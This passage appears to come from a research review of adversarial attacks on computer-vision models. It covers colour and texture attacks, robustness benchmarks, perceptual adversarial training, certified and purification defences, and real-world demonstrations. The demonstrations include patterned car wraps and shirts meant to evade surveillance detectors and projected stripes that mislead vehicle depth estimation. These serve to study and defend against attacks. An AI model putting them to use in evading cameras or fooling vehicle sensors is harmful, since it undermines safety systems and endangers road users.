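The researchers also froze the filters of a network trained only on ordinary photographs, then used blurred images to retrain only the settings that scale and shift the filters' outputs. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 43% to 77%. The network apparently already had features that survive blur, but gave them too little weight.

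In a broader comparison, *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) also found shape bias to be a poor predictor of how well networks generalize. It tested 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. Networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Among the networks that were not adversarially trained, a higher shape bias correlated with better results only on sketches, cartoons and similar images, and only moderately.

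The only adversarial test in this comparison was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats gradient-sign steps within a norm bound. The networks that resisted it best had a shape bias of about 50%, but all of them had undergone adversarial training, which may explain both their resistance and their shape bias. Resistance to PGD was unrelated to most of the other scores. A network's accuracy on noisy or blurred pictures is therefore weak evidence of how well it resists any attack, including one that changes colours.

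### A developmental visual diet

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, raised shape bias much further. Their training images start out blurred, faint and grey, then gradually become clear, imitating human vision from birth to the age of 25. For colour, they mix each photograph with a greyscale copy:

image at age t = (1 − S) · greyscale copy + S · original

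S rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adults, following published measurements of colour sensitivity.

A ResNet-50 trained this way on 1.5 million images reached a shape bias of 90%, compared with 34% after ordinary training. A more balanced version reached 83% but lost about four percentage points of accuracy. Most of the effect came from contrast. Training that changed only contrast gave a shape bias of 73%, while training that changed only blur gave 41%.

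The balanced network was also more robust to 16 corruptions covering noise, blur, weather and image quality. At the strongest settings, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on noisy, blurred and bad-weather images. This may be partly because it was trained on many blurred and low-contrast pictures, although the ordinary network's training also included some random blur.

Lu and colleagues' adversarial tests were very mild. Accuracy under PGD rose from 11% to 39%, but the L-infinity limit was only 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Their "black-box attacks" add random noise and don't search for a change that fools the classifier. They didn't test recolouring, texture transfer or photo filters as attacks, so their results can't show whether a near-human shape bias protects against any of them.

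### Training with an event camera

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) tested a colour change in *The Shape of Events*. An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so it captures edges well but not colour. The researchers used a network trained on event recordings of ImageNet photographs as a teacher. A ResNet-34 was then trained on ordinary colour photographs to match both the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities. This ResNet-34 had a shape bias of 38%, compared with 21% for one trained without the teacher.

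They then rotated the hue of whole images and averaged accuracy over ten angles. The last column of the table shows that average divided by accuracy on unaltered images.

| Training of ResNet-34 | Unaltered images | Average over hue rotations | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 61.8% | 84% |
| Event-camera teacher | 69.7% | 65.4% | 94% |
| Edge-map teacher | 71.1% | 66.1% | 93% |
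| Ordinary and stylised photographs | 72.2% | 62.3% | 86% |
| Random noise | 74.4% | 62.6% | 84% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity limit of 8/255 | 66.0% | 50.6% | 77% |

The event-camera teacher helped, but shape bias is probably not the reason. The network with the edge-map teacher did equally well on rotated hues, although its shape bias was only 27%. Stylised photographs barely helped. Adversarial training, which sharply raised shape bias in other tests, made the network worse at handling colour changes.

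Hiding colour from the teacher isn't enough either. Kihara and colleagues trained another teacher on the differences between two greyscale copies of each picture, and its student averaged 58.4% on rotated hues, below the ordinary network. Learning from edges seems to reduce the dependence on colour, but the experiment doesn't show why.

A hue rotation at fixed angles is also much weaker than a search like Hosseini and Poovendran's. Average accuracy over ten angles could stay high even if the network mislabelled each picture at one of them. A better test would count the pictures that the network labels correctly at all ten angles, which would need no new training.

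When the researchers used a longer and more varied training recipe for both networks, the event-trained network's colour advantage shrank from 3.6 to 1.8 percentage points, and its advantage against adversarial noise disappeared. They had tested such noise only up to 1/255. The event-trained network was also sensitive to contrast, which many photo filters change.

### How adversarial changes affect people

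If people made no use of the features that adversarial noise alters, the noise shouldn't push their choices towards the attacker's class. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 38 people. The researchers altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, changing pixel values by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each picture appeared for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by patterns that interrupted visual processing. Participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

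Noise this strong could cause mistakes merely by making a picture harder to see. As a control, the researchers turned the noise upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but left it with little effect on networks. Participants each judged one to three pairs of classes, and in 61 of the 91 combinations of participant and pair, they were less accurate with the adversarial noise than with the flipped noise.

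In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, participants might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered so that a network would classify it as a dog, and have to choose "cat" or "dog". They chose the class the attack targeted more than half the time for all three pairs. A general loss of image quality can't explain this, because it wouldn't favour one wrong answer over the other.

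In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (*eLife*, 2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers are more sceptical about such similarities. They mainly criticise *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), which mostly used synthetic patterns that resemble no particular object but that networks label with confidence. Zhou and Firestone reported that about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. However, when participants chose from 48 labels, they agreed with the network on only about 10% of images, compared with 2% for guessing. By Zhou and Firestone's method of counting, about 45% of blindfolded participants would also have counted as agreeing.

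Dujmović and colleagues then showed people ten of these patterns with four possible labels each. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels also suited the pattern's colours or curves, the figure fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. People seem to have used superficial features to rule out unlikely answers. These results don't contradict the findings of Elsayed and colleagues, who altered real photographs. Dujmović and colleagues accept those findings but stress that the effect was small.

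In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit and used much weaker noise, between 2 and 16 levels. In one experiment, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same photograph. The researchers had pushed one copy towards "cat", for instance, and the other towards "truck". They asked which copy looked more like a cat in some trials and more like a truck in others. People's answers changed with the question, so they weren't simply picking the clearer or more distorted copy.

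With changes of only two levels, people chose the expected copy 52% of the time. A network that the researchers hadn't used to make the images did so 85.3% of the time. If every choice that the noise didn't determine was a guess, the noise determined about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's.

The shift is small but statistically reliable, which suggests that people and networks share some sensitivity to the same patterns, so not all non-robust features are invisible to people. But people give these patterns very little weight when the main object is clear, and the noise does not fool them as it fools networks. When participants had to name the class of a single altered image, they made few mistakes even at 16 levels.

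Veerabadran and colleagues also compared noise made with a convolutional network and noise made with a transformer. People more often judged images with the transformer's noise to resemble the target class. The transformer had a slightly higher shape bias (46.9% against 41.7%), and its noise followed edges more closely. The two networks also differed in other ways, so this only suggests that shape matters.

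These studies of people mostly don't cover colour attacks. Dujmović and colleagues point out that a hue shift is plainly visible, so the limits of human eyesight can't explain why it doesn't fool people. People see the new colour and still name the object by its other features.

### Causal claims beyond norm bounds

The recolouring experiments support the claim that networks learn to depend on colour and that this dependence causes some of their errors. Changing only how a ResNet-34 was trained changed how much accuracy it lost when the hue was rotated. Converting images to greyscale also removed most of the effect of Natural Color Fool. Neither result shows how much of the success of an optimised attack such as cAdv comes from this dependence, because cAdv can also exploit finer patterns tuned to one network.

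The evidence doesn't support the claim that a low shape bias causes the failures, or that raising it will fix them. To test this directly for texture attacks, researchers could run tAdv against networks with the same accuracy but different shape biases. For photo filters, they would need to search over filter settings for each network, since average accuracy on blur or noise is a poor substitute.

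Researchers could also repeat the mislabelled-image experiment with cAdv. They would recolour photographs of dogs until a network classified them as cats, label them "cat", train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary photographs. People would need to confirm that the recoloured animals still looked like dogs, because the changes would no longer be small. High accuracy on the ordinary photographs would show that the misleading colours also carry real information about the class, which Ilyas and colleagues have shown only for small pixel changes.

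## Tests of defences against attacks they were not trained on

Most defences prepare a classifier for one kind of attack, but an attacker can use another. Researchers have therefore tested defended networks on warped, snowy and recoloured images that the networks were not trained on. Training against pixel noise partly protects against other changes, but much less than against the noise itself, and it lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs.

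### The set of allowed changes

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss J low even on the worst image an attacker could make from each training image x:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in T(x) of J(θ, x′, y) ]

Here E is the average over the training images and y is the correct label. T(x) is the set of images that the attacker may make from x. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) call this set the attack space in *Position*. Under an L2 limit of 0.5, for example, T(x) contains every image within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 of x.

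Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The training program approximates it by attacking the current network for a few steps, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. It makes new attacked images as the weights change.

Changes outside T(x), the set of changes considered in training, have no effect on the training objective. Suppose a photograph has a loss of 0.2, the worst noise within the limit raises it to 0.9, and the worst hue shift raises it to 4. If T(x) contains only noise within that limit, the objective uses the loss of 0.9, and the hue shift has no effect on training.

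Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, showed that training a network against one attack can leave it vulnerable to others. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, using a single attack for each network, and tested every network on five attacks. One of these, the JPEG attack, changes the numbers stored in a compressed JPEG file rather than changing the pixels directly. The table gives each network's accuracy.

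| Trained against | Unaltered images | L-infinity noise | L2 noise | JPEG attack | Pixel flow | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| L-infinity noise | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% |
| L2 noise | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% |
| JPEG attack | 84.8% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 74.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% |
| Pixel flow | 77.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 65.3% | 2.9% |
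| ReColorAdv | 90.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 69.3% |

Training against the recolouring attack ReColorAdv worked well against that attack and did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images, but it gave almost no protection against the other four attacks.

A network trained against L-infinity noise was 37.5% accurate on images recoloured by ReColorAdv, probably because this attack keeps its colour changes fairly small. Hosseini and Poovendran's search, which can use any hue, fooled a similarly trained network on most images. A defence that works reasonably well against mild recolouring can therefore still fail against strong recolouring.

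### The first ImageNet-UA benchmark

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark called ImageNet-UA to measure this gap. They used eight attacks. Three add noise under an L1, L2 or L-infinity limit, where L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. The JPEG attack is the fourth, and the other four work as follows:

- Fog adjusts the settings of a program that draws fog over the picture.
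- Snow adjusts the brightness and direction of simulated snowflakes.
- Gabor covers the picture with a striped texture and adjusts properties such as the direction of the stripes.
- Elastic warps the picture, like the pixel-flow attack, but smooths the movement so that it works on large images.

The researchers trained 48 networks on the same 100 classes against these attacks at various strengths. They then attacked each network for 200 steps, trying to make it predict a randomly chosen wrong class.

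Raw accuracies are hard to compare because some attacks are stronger than others. The benchmark therefore divides a network's accuracy by the best accuracy that training against the same attack can achieve. For an attack A at six strengths ε₁ to ε₆, the score is

UAR(A) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ, M) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ)

Acc is the accuracy of the network M under attack. ATA is the highest accuracy under that attack among networks trained against it. If M's six accuracies add up to 180 and the six ATA values add up to 360, M scores 50. The overall score for unforeseen attacks, mUAR, is the average of M's scores against the L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor attacks.

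The next table shows some of the results. The limits are on the scale of 0 to 255 for each pixel value.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | L-infinity score | Score on unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, limit 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
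| L2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L2, limit 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Raising the L-infinity limit from 4 to 32 improved the L-infinity score by 16 points but lowered the score on unforeseen attacks by more than 10. Anyone who tested only L-infinity noise would have concluded that the defence had improved. Kang and colleagues suggest that the networks fit L-infinity noise and get worse at everything else as a result. The general loss of accuracy can't fully explain the lower score on unforeseen attacks, because the network with an L2 limit of 4,800 did even worse on unaltered images and still scored 50.5.

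Adding a second kind of noise to the training hardly helped. Networks trained on both L2 and L-infinity noise reached 50.9 at best and required twice the computation.

Kang and colleagues also tested networks that had not been adversarially trained. Adding stylised photographs to the training data, which raises shape bias, increased a ResNet-50's score only from 13.2 to 14.6. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of randomly altered copies of each picture, increased it to 23.2. Neither method lowered accuracy on unaltered images. The small gain from stylised photographs is further evidence against shape bias as a general defence.

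### The enlarged benchmark

In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues published a much larger version of the benchmark under the same title. It has 19 attacks, all of the form

x′ = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The norm here limits the settings δ of a distortion A, such as the brightness of each snowflake, and not the change in the pixels. Eight core attacks count towards the main score. They keep JPEG, Gabor, Elastic and Snow, and add wood grain, coloured "glitch" bars, kaleidoscope shapes and coarse pixels. The new score, UA2, is simply the average accuracy over the eight:

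UA2 = (1/8) Σ_A Acc(A, ε_A, f)

To check whether people could still recognise the objects, the researchers had four people label each image from a list of choices. The majority was right for 95.4% of unaltered images and 91.2% of attacked ones. Glitch was the exception, at 80.2%, so some of the networks' errors on that attack may be on images that people also failed to recognise.

The table includes each network's lowest accuracy on any core attack, because an attacker can choose the one that works best.

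| Network | Unaltered images | UA2 | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% (kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity limit of 8/255 | 54.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% (kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, L2 limit of 5 | 56.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% (kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% (JPEG) |
| ViT-base, L-infinity limit of 4/255 | 76.8% | 25.8% | 8.1% (kaleidoscope) |
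| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 27.7% | 14.2% (snow) |

L2 adversarial training again beat L-infinity training on ResNet-50, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 20 percentage points while raising accuracy under attack by 12. ConvNeXt-V2 and DINOv2 scored higher without adversarial training. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that general progress in computer vision has brought some robustness to unforeseen attacks.

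DINOv2's score may be too high, however. Under L-infinity noise of up to 4/255, it kept 15.3% accuracy against the benchmark's standard gradient attack but 0.0% against AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. Quadrupling the noise limit from 2/255 to 8/255 should have made the standard attack far more effective, but DINOv2's accuracy fell only from 16.7% to 14.4%. The core attacks use the same kind of gradient search, so they may also have missed many of DINOv2's errors.

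The attacks depend heavily on gradients. In one comparison, a random search with 1,000 tries per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient search cut it to 7.2%. Random search is enough for a hue shift, but these distortions have many more settings.

Adversarial training can increase errors for an operator who mostly receives images that nobody has attacked. When Kaufmann and colleagues applied the same distortions without optimising them, an ordinary ResNet-50 was 55.2% accurate and the L2-trained one 43.2%. The L2-trained network scored lower because it was already less accurate on unaltered images, although it kept a slightly larger share of that accuracy (77% against 73%).

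Some combinations reduce this drawback. On CIFAR-10, adding PixMix, a way of varying the training images, to L-infinity training at 4/255 raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1% and accuracy on unaltered images from 89.3% to 91.4%. Meta Noise Generation, which learns which noise to train on, reached a UA2 of 51.1%. The paper compares this with 21.4% for an L2-trained network, but an L-infinity-trained one scored 39.8%, so the gain over the best ordinary defence is about 11 points.

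The attacks that count towards UA2 produce little that resembles a recoloured photograph. Glitch, which is counted, moves the colour channels sideways within bars, but an attack on hue, saturation and value is among the 11 that aren't. A high UA2 shows that a network tolerates varied distortions, but it is weak evidence that the network resists colour attacks.

### Training within a perceptual limit

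Laidlaw and colleagues tried to defend against many attacks at once by training against every change that people would barely notice. To estimate how different two images look to people, they used LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a distance measure that compares a neural network's responses to them.

At each position in each layer, LPIPS scales the filters' responses so that their squares add up to 1. It then divides the responses ĝ_l of layer l by the square root of the layer's width times its height, and joins all the layers into one long list:

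φ(x) = ( ĝ₁(x)/√(w₁h₁), …, ĝ_L(x)/√(w_L h_L) )

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Suppose a layer's two filters respond to the original image with (3, 4) at every position, which scaling turns into (0.6, 0.8). If the altered image gives (4, 3), scaling turns that into (0.8, 0.6), and the layer's distance is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. If the responses instead double to (6, 8), the distance is 0, because scaling gives (0.6, 0.8) again.

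To check LPIPS against human perception, the researchers showed people an image and its altered copy for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. They tested seven attacks at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance for each attack closely tracked how often people noticed a difference, with a correlation of 0.94. These are averages over many images, and Fazlija and colleagues found that similarity scores were much poorer at predicting which individual images from the same attack looked modified.

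Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses the usual objective, with T(x) as the set of images within a chosen LPIPS distance of x. One advantage is that a single moderate limit can cover many attacks of similar visibility, because their LPIPS distances are similar. An L2 or L-infinity limit would have to be huge to cover the same attacks, because their sizes in those norms differ so much.

On the 100 ImageNet classes, the best PAT network, which was trained on neither attack, was 45.1% accurate under ReColorAdv and 51.3% under pixel flow. It classified 32.5% of the images correctly under every one of the five attacks, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L-infinity training. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 72.6%, which is 16.5 percentage points below ordinary training and slightly below L2 training.

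PAT's lead is smaller in other comparisons. On CIFAR-10, one version of PAT withstood all the tested noise, flow and colour attacks on 21.9% of images, compared with 21.4% for a network trained directly on those attacks, which was also slightly more accurate on unaltered images. But PAT took about a quarter of the training time and required no knowledge of the attacks. On the 100-class version of the enlarged benchmark, Kaufmann and colleagues measured a UA2 of 26.2% for PAT and 25.0% for L2 training. Adding a penalty that keeps the network's higher-level features stable raised PAT's UA2 to 29.5%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 75.0% to 69.4%.

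PAT also failed against a strong attack limited by LPIPS, the same measure PAT uses in training. Laidlaw and colleagues designed the attack to raise the loss as far as possible, with a penalty only when the image exceeds the LPIPS limit. It cut the most resistant network's accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes to 2.4%. PAT uses a faster, rougher version of this attack in training, so the network is never trained on the worst images within the limit.

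Many colour attacks make changes that PAT wasn't designed to cover. Laidlaw and colleagues intended it for changes that people can't see, but participants in Fazlija and colleagues' study readily noticed the changes made by cAdv and Natural Color Fool. Raising the LPIPS limit to include such images would probably reduce accuracy further.

### Guarantees for brightness, contrast and blur

A test can show only that particular attacks failed, whereas a certificate is a proof that no change within a stated range can alter the classifier's answer. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) presents certificates for several common photo edits.

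Their method builds on randomised smoothing, in which a smoothed classifier classifies many randomly altered copies of an image and gives the most common answer. For brightness, the program alters each copy by adding the same random number to all its pixels. It draws a new number for each copy from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ.

Suppose the winning class gets a share of at least p_A of the votes, and no other class gets more than p_B. Then the answer stays the same for every brightness change b that satisfies

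|b| < (τ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2 and Φ⁻¹(0.023) ≈ −2. If τ is 0.2, p_A is 0.977 and p_B is 0.023, the guarantee covers any change smaller than 0.1 × (2 − (−2)) = 0.4, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. This is about 25 times an L-infinity limit of 4/255.

The proof works because brightening an image by b and then adding random numbers has the same effect as adding random numbers whose average is b, so the attacker can only shift the bell curve. If b is 0.3, the curve moves by 1.5 standard deviations, and the winning class keeps at least Φ(2 − 1.5), or 69%, of the votes. The guarantee ends when b is 0.4, because the lower bound is then 50%.

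Gaussian blur has the same useful property, since two blurs in a row equal one stronger blur. Contrast needs a more complicated formula. Rotation and scaling are harder still because the program has to estimate values between pixels, so two turns of 15 degrees don't give exactly the same image as one turn of 30.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 500 ImageNet photographs. Each vote on brightness, contrast or blur used 100,000 altered copies. Using that many allows 99.9% confidence in the estimates but would be slow for a system with many users. The middle column below gives the share of photographs with a correct and guaranteed answer.

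| Changes covered | Guaranteed accuracy | Undefended network under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast ±40% | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 8.2% |
| Blur up to 10, shifts up to 10 pixels, brightness and contrast ±20% | 32.8% | 4.0% |

These figures also set an upper limit on how much the defence reduced accuracy on unaltered images. A guaranteed answer is correct for the unaltered image too, so the brightness defence must have been at least 70.0% accurate on unaltered images. The undefended network scored 74.4%, so the defence reduced accuracy by at most 4.4 percentage points. By the same reasoning, the reduction was at most 13 points for brightness with contrast and 23 for blur.

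A defence that comes with a guarantee can still do worse in practice than no defence. When attackers could enlarge or shrink the picture by up to 30%, the defended network's accuracy fell to 36.4%, compared with 49.8% for the undefended one.

The certificates cover only the edits they were computed for, so they don't apply to a hue shift, a different tint for each object, or the 64-piece lightness curve that Huang and colleagues used. Combining edits also weakens the certificates quickly, as the last row of the table shows. Even a plain brightness change may fall outside the proof, because the formula lets pixel values go above white or below black, while an ordinary image file cuts them off at those limits. Unlike any result from adversarial training, a certificate still holds within its range if someone later invents a better way to search for attacks.

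### Purification with diffusion models

Purification cleans the image before the classifier sees it, so the classifier needs no retraining. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, the first purification method to use both the forward and reverse processes of a diffusion model. It adds random noise to the image, which is meant to mask the attacker's changes, and then removes the noise step by step.

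A purifier must add enough noise to remove the attack without destroying the content of the picture, according to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023). According to *LightPure* (2024), purifiers need only 7.5% to 15% of the steps in the full noising process, because adversarial changes are typically small.

That reasoning doesn't extend to large colour changes. In the noising formula for diffusion models, a kept fraction ᾱ of 0.8 shrinks the attacker's change to √0.8, or 89%, of its size and adds noise with a standard deviation of √0.2, or 0.45. A pixel change of 4/255 shrinks to 0.014, about a thirtieth of that standard deviation. The hue shift that turned a red pixel yellow raised its green level by 160/255, which shrinks to 0.56, more than the standard deviation. A colour cast also covers thousands of neighbouring pixels, across which the random noise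 averages out. The denoiser can therefore still detect the new colour, and it tends to keep it if it looks natural.

*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes another design, which starts from pure noise and uses the attacked image as a guide at every step. This guidance may also carry the attacked image's altered colours into the generated image.

Purifiers are difficult to test properly. An attacker needs gradients through the whole cleaning process, which takes a lot of memory, and the random noise makes each run different. As with the blur defence that Xiao and colleagues tested, an attack that ignores the purifier makes it look better than it is. Stronger attacks average the loss over K random runs:

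J(x′) = (1/K) Σₖ L(F(x′; ωₖ), y)

F is the purifier and classifier together, and ωₖ is the random noise in run k. The attacker follows the gradient of this average, so that the change works whatever noise the purifier adds.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, used this approach with a diffusion purifier that is relatively easy to differentiate. They then tested the resulting images on other purifiers that used filtering, compression or diffusion. The images succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, with changes of at most 4/255. The attacker knew the classifier but not which purifier protected it.

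This result is serious because purifiers should handle faint noise best. It also undermines keeping the purifier secret or switching between several at random, because an attacker who prepares for one may get past the others.

### Updating a defence after a new attack

Dai and colleagues doubt that any single model will resist every attack that people may invent. They cite a benchmark with a wide range of attacks in which the best defence kept only 3.3% accuracy against the most damaging one. They propose judging defences partly on how quickly they recover, a property they call adversarial resilience. When a new attack appears, a resilient defence should meet four conditions:

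- Its error on attacks it already knows stays below a limit δ_k.
- Its error on the new attack stays below a looser limit δ_u from the start.
- Within a short time Δt, an update brings the error on the new attack below δ_k as well.
- Its error on unaltered images stays low throughout.

Updating a defence after a new attack appears seems more realistic than resisting every attack in advance, and training results suggest this is partly achievable for colour. When Laidlaw and colleagues included ReColorAdv in training, accuracy under that attack rose from 2.4% to 69.3%. But that network failed against every other attack, so an update would also have to preserve the defence's existing protection.

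Recovery also depends on someone noticing the attack and collecting examples of it, which is harder when honest users upload similar filtered pictures.

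## Reports from cameras and online platforms in use

There are few publicly documented attacks outside the laboratory that change colour or texture. The cameras in recent reports used object detectors or depth estimators, and most of these reports describe demonstrations. The best evidence about deployed classifiers comes from phishing pages and advertisements that criminals altered to get past automatic filters.

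An object detector draws boxes around possible objects in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence score. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, so to hide an object, an attacker has to keep every box on it below that threshold.

### Patterned cars and shirts

In August 2026, the security professional Bill Swearingen and the YouTube channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern. They drove it past a Flock camera, which photographs passing cars and reads their number plates. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes Swearingen as saying, "We proved it was effective." Carscoops made the same claim in its headline, *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026).

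Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), published in September, is a later and less favourable account. It reported that the camera gave the uncovered car a confidence score above 90%. Swearingen said that the camera saves a photograph only if the score is at least 75%. The camera still detected the car when the pattern covered the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

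This was a demonstration on a real product rather than a measurement. Carscoops gives no number of passes and mentions no test with plain film over the same windows. Windows probably help a detector recognise a car, so plain film might have had some of the same effect. According to Fast Company Middle East (2026), noRecognition, the project behind the pattern, is a crowdfunded clothing brand, so Swearingen also has a commercial interest in the result.

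Swearingen told reporters that the patterns had defeated all 11 open-source detectors in the project's own digital tests, about 31 million in total. The failure with only the bodywork covered shows that such tests do not reliably predict performance against a complete camera system. Carscoops reports that Flock's cameras also use details such as the wheels and the car's heat signature, and a printed pattern has no obvious way to change those.

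In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes standing in front of a camera that the artist Simon Weckert had set up with YOLO, a widely used family of open-source object detectors. A green box labelled "PERSON" disappeared when Koebler held up Weckert's patterned shirt and returned when he lowered it. Koebler mentions no comparison with an ordinary shirt, which would also have hidden part of his body.

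Weckert designed the shirt in response to police cameras at Kotbusser Tor, a Berlin underground station, but can't say whether it works on them because the police haven't disclosed which software they use. His pattern would have to transfer to an unknown detector, and transfer has been unreliable in laboratory experiments. He expects to make a new pattern for each new version of YOLO.

A detector has a chance to spot a moving object in every frame where the object is visible. If a pattern hides a car in 90% of frames and the car is in view for 20 frames, the detector would miss it in all 20 about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), assuming the frames are independent. The true figure would be higher because neighbouring frames look alike, but the success rate per image can still greatly overstate an attacker's chance of passing undetected.

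Anyone can see these patterns. A person would easily recognise the Yaris as a car, and Carscoops remarks that it would be easy to pick out among a million others. This doesn't matter to the driver if software alone decides whether to save a photograph, but it does if the police later ask witnesses about the car or search other footage, because the pattern doesn't stop cameras from recording. The demonstrations support Gilmer and colleagues' argument that attackers often don't need imperceptible changes. Schappert (2026), in *Fighting Flock*, reports that people trying to avoid these cameras use methods ranging from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns.

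### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

A depth estimator predicts how far away things are instead of assigning a class label. An attack on it succeeds if the estimate is wrong but a person would still judge the distance correctly.

Stereo systems use two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, and a distant object in nearly the same position. If f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and d the shift between the two positions, the depth is

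Z = f · B / d

With f at 1,000 pixels and B at 0.3 metres, a shift of 30 pixels means that the object is 10 metres away. To find the shift, the software looks for the part of the right-hand image that best matches each part of the left-hand one. On a pattern that repeats every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match just as well as 30. These would put the object at 15 or 7.5 metres. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes the ambiguity as

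C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

Here C measures how poorly the images match at pixel x, s is the distance after which the pattern repeats, and n is any whole number.

University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how a team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A system viewing it from behind judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. They used simulations and a real vehicle at the university's closed test site, but did not test in traffic. The announcement gives no error sizes or success rates.

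Repeating a simple pattern, such as stripes, doesn't always work as an attack. In one example from *DepthVanish*, the system estimated that a small patch with a repeated pattern was 7.1 metres away, when the true distance was 7 metres. Rampazzi's team reports that a small pattern can be enough if an attacker places it well. The two results are compatible because they involve different patterns and systems.

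Rampazzi also points out that ordinary objects, such as a fence with regular slats, can cause the same error. This is a safety problem even without an attacker, because a vehicle may brake near a fence for no reason. The team's defences target the ambiguity that causes the error. For conventional algorithms, they added a software check that recognises repeated patterns and prevents the wrong match.

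### Physical tests and simulations

Gupta and Passerone (2026) survey attacks on the vision systems of self-driving cars in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. They cover work ranging from studies of real signs in sunlight to computer simulations. The table gives some examples that involve light, colour or texture.

| Change | System misled | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reflected onto a speed-limit sign | Sign classifier, which read 30 km/h as 80 | Real sign |
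| Light that produces stripes in the camera image | Sign classifier | Real lamps and camera |
| Printed patch | YOLOv3 object detector | Real scenes, indoors and outdoors |
| Poster that looks like part of the road | Detector that locates objects in 3D | Physical test as well as digital ones |
| Camouflage pattern on a vehicle | Vehicle detectors | Scale model and the CARLA driving simulator |

The physical tests show that an attack can still work when a camera captures it in real light, but they don't show how a car in traffic would respond. Gupta and Passerone consider the sensor input the most exposed part of these systems, since patches, signs and lamps are cheap and require no access to the model. They base this on how easy an attack would be, not on a count of attacks. They add that the studies use different data, models and measures, which makes them hard to compare directly.

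To illustrate lighting effects, Gupta and Passerone altered one photograph of a vehicle and gave each version to Inception-v3, a network that wasn't trained for driving. It labelled the original "racer" with 12% confidence. Darker surroundings raised its confidence to 73%, while brighter light changed the label to "sports car" and a sun flare changed it to "planetarium". This was not a road test, and Gupta and Passerone state that it is not a security evaluation.

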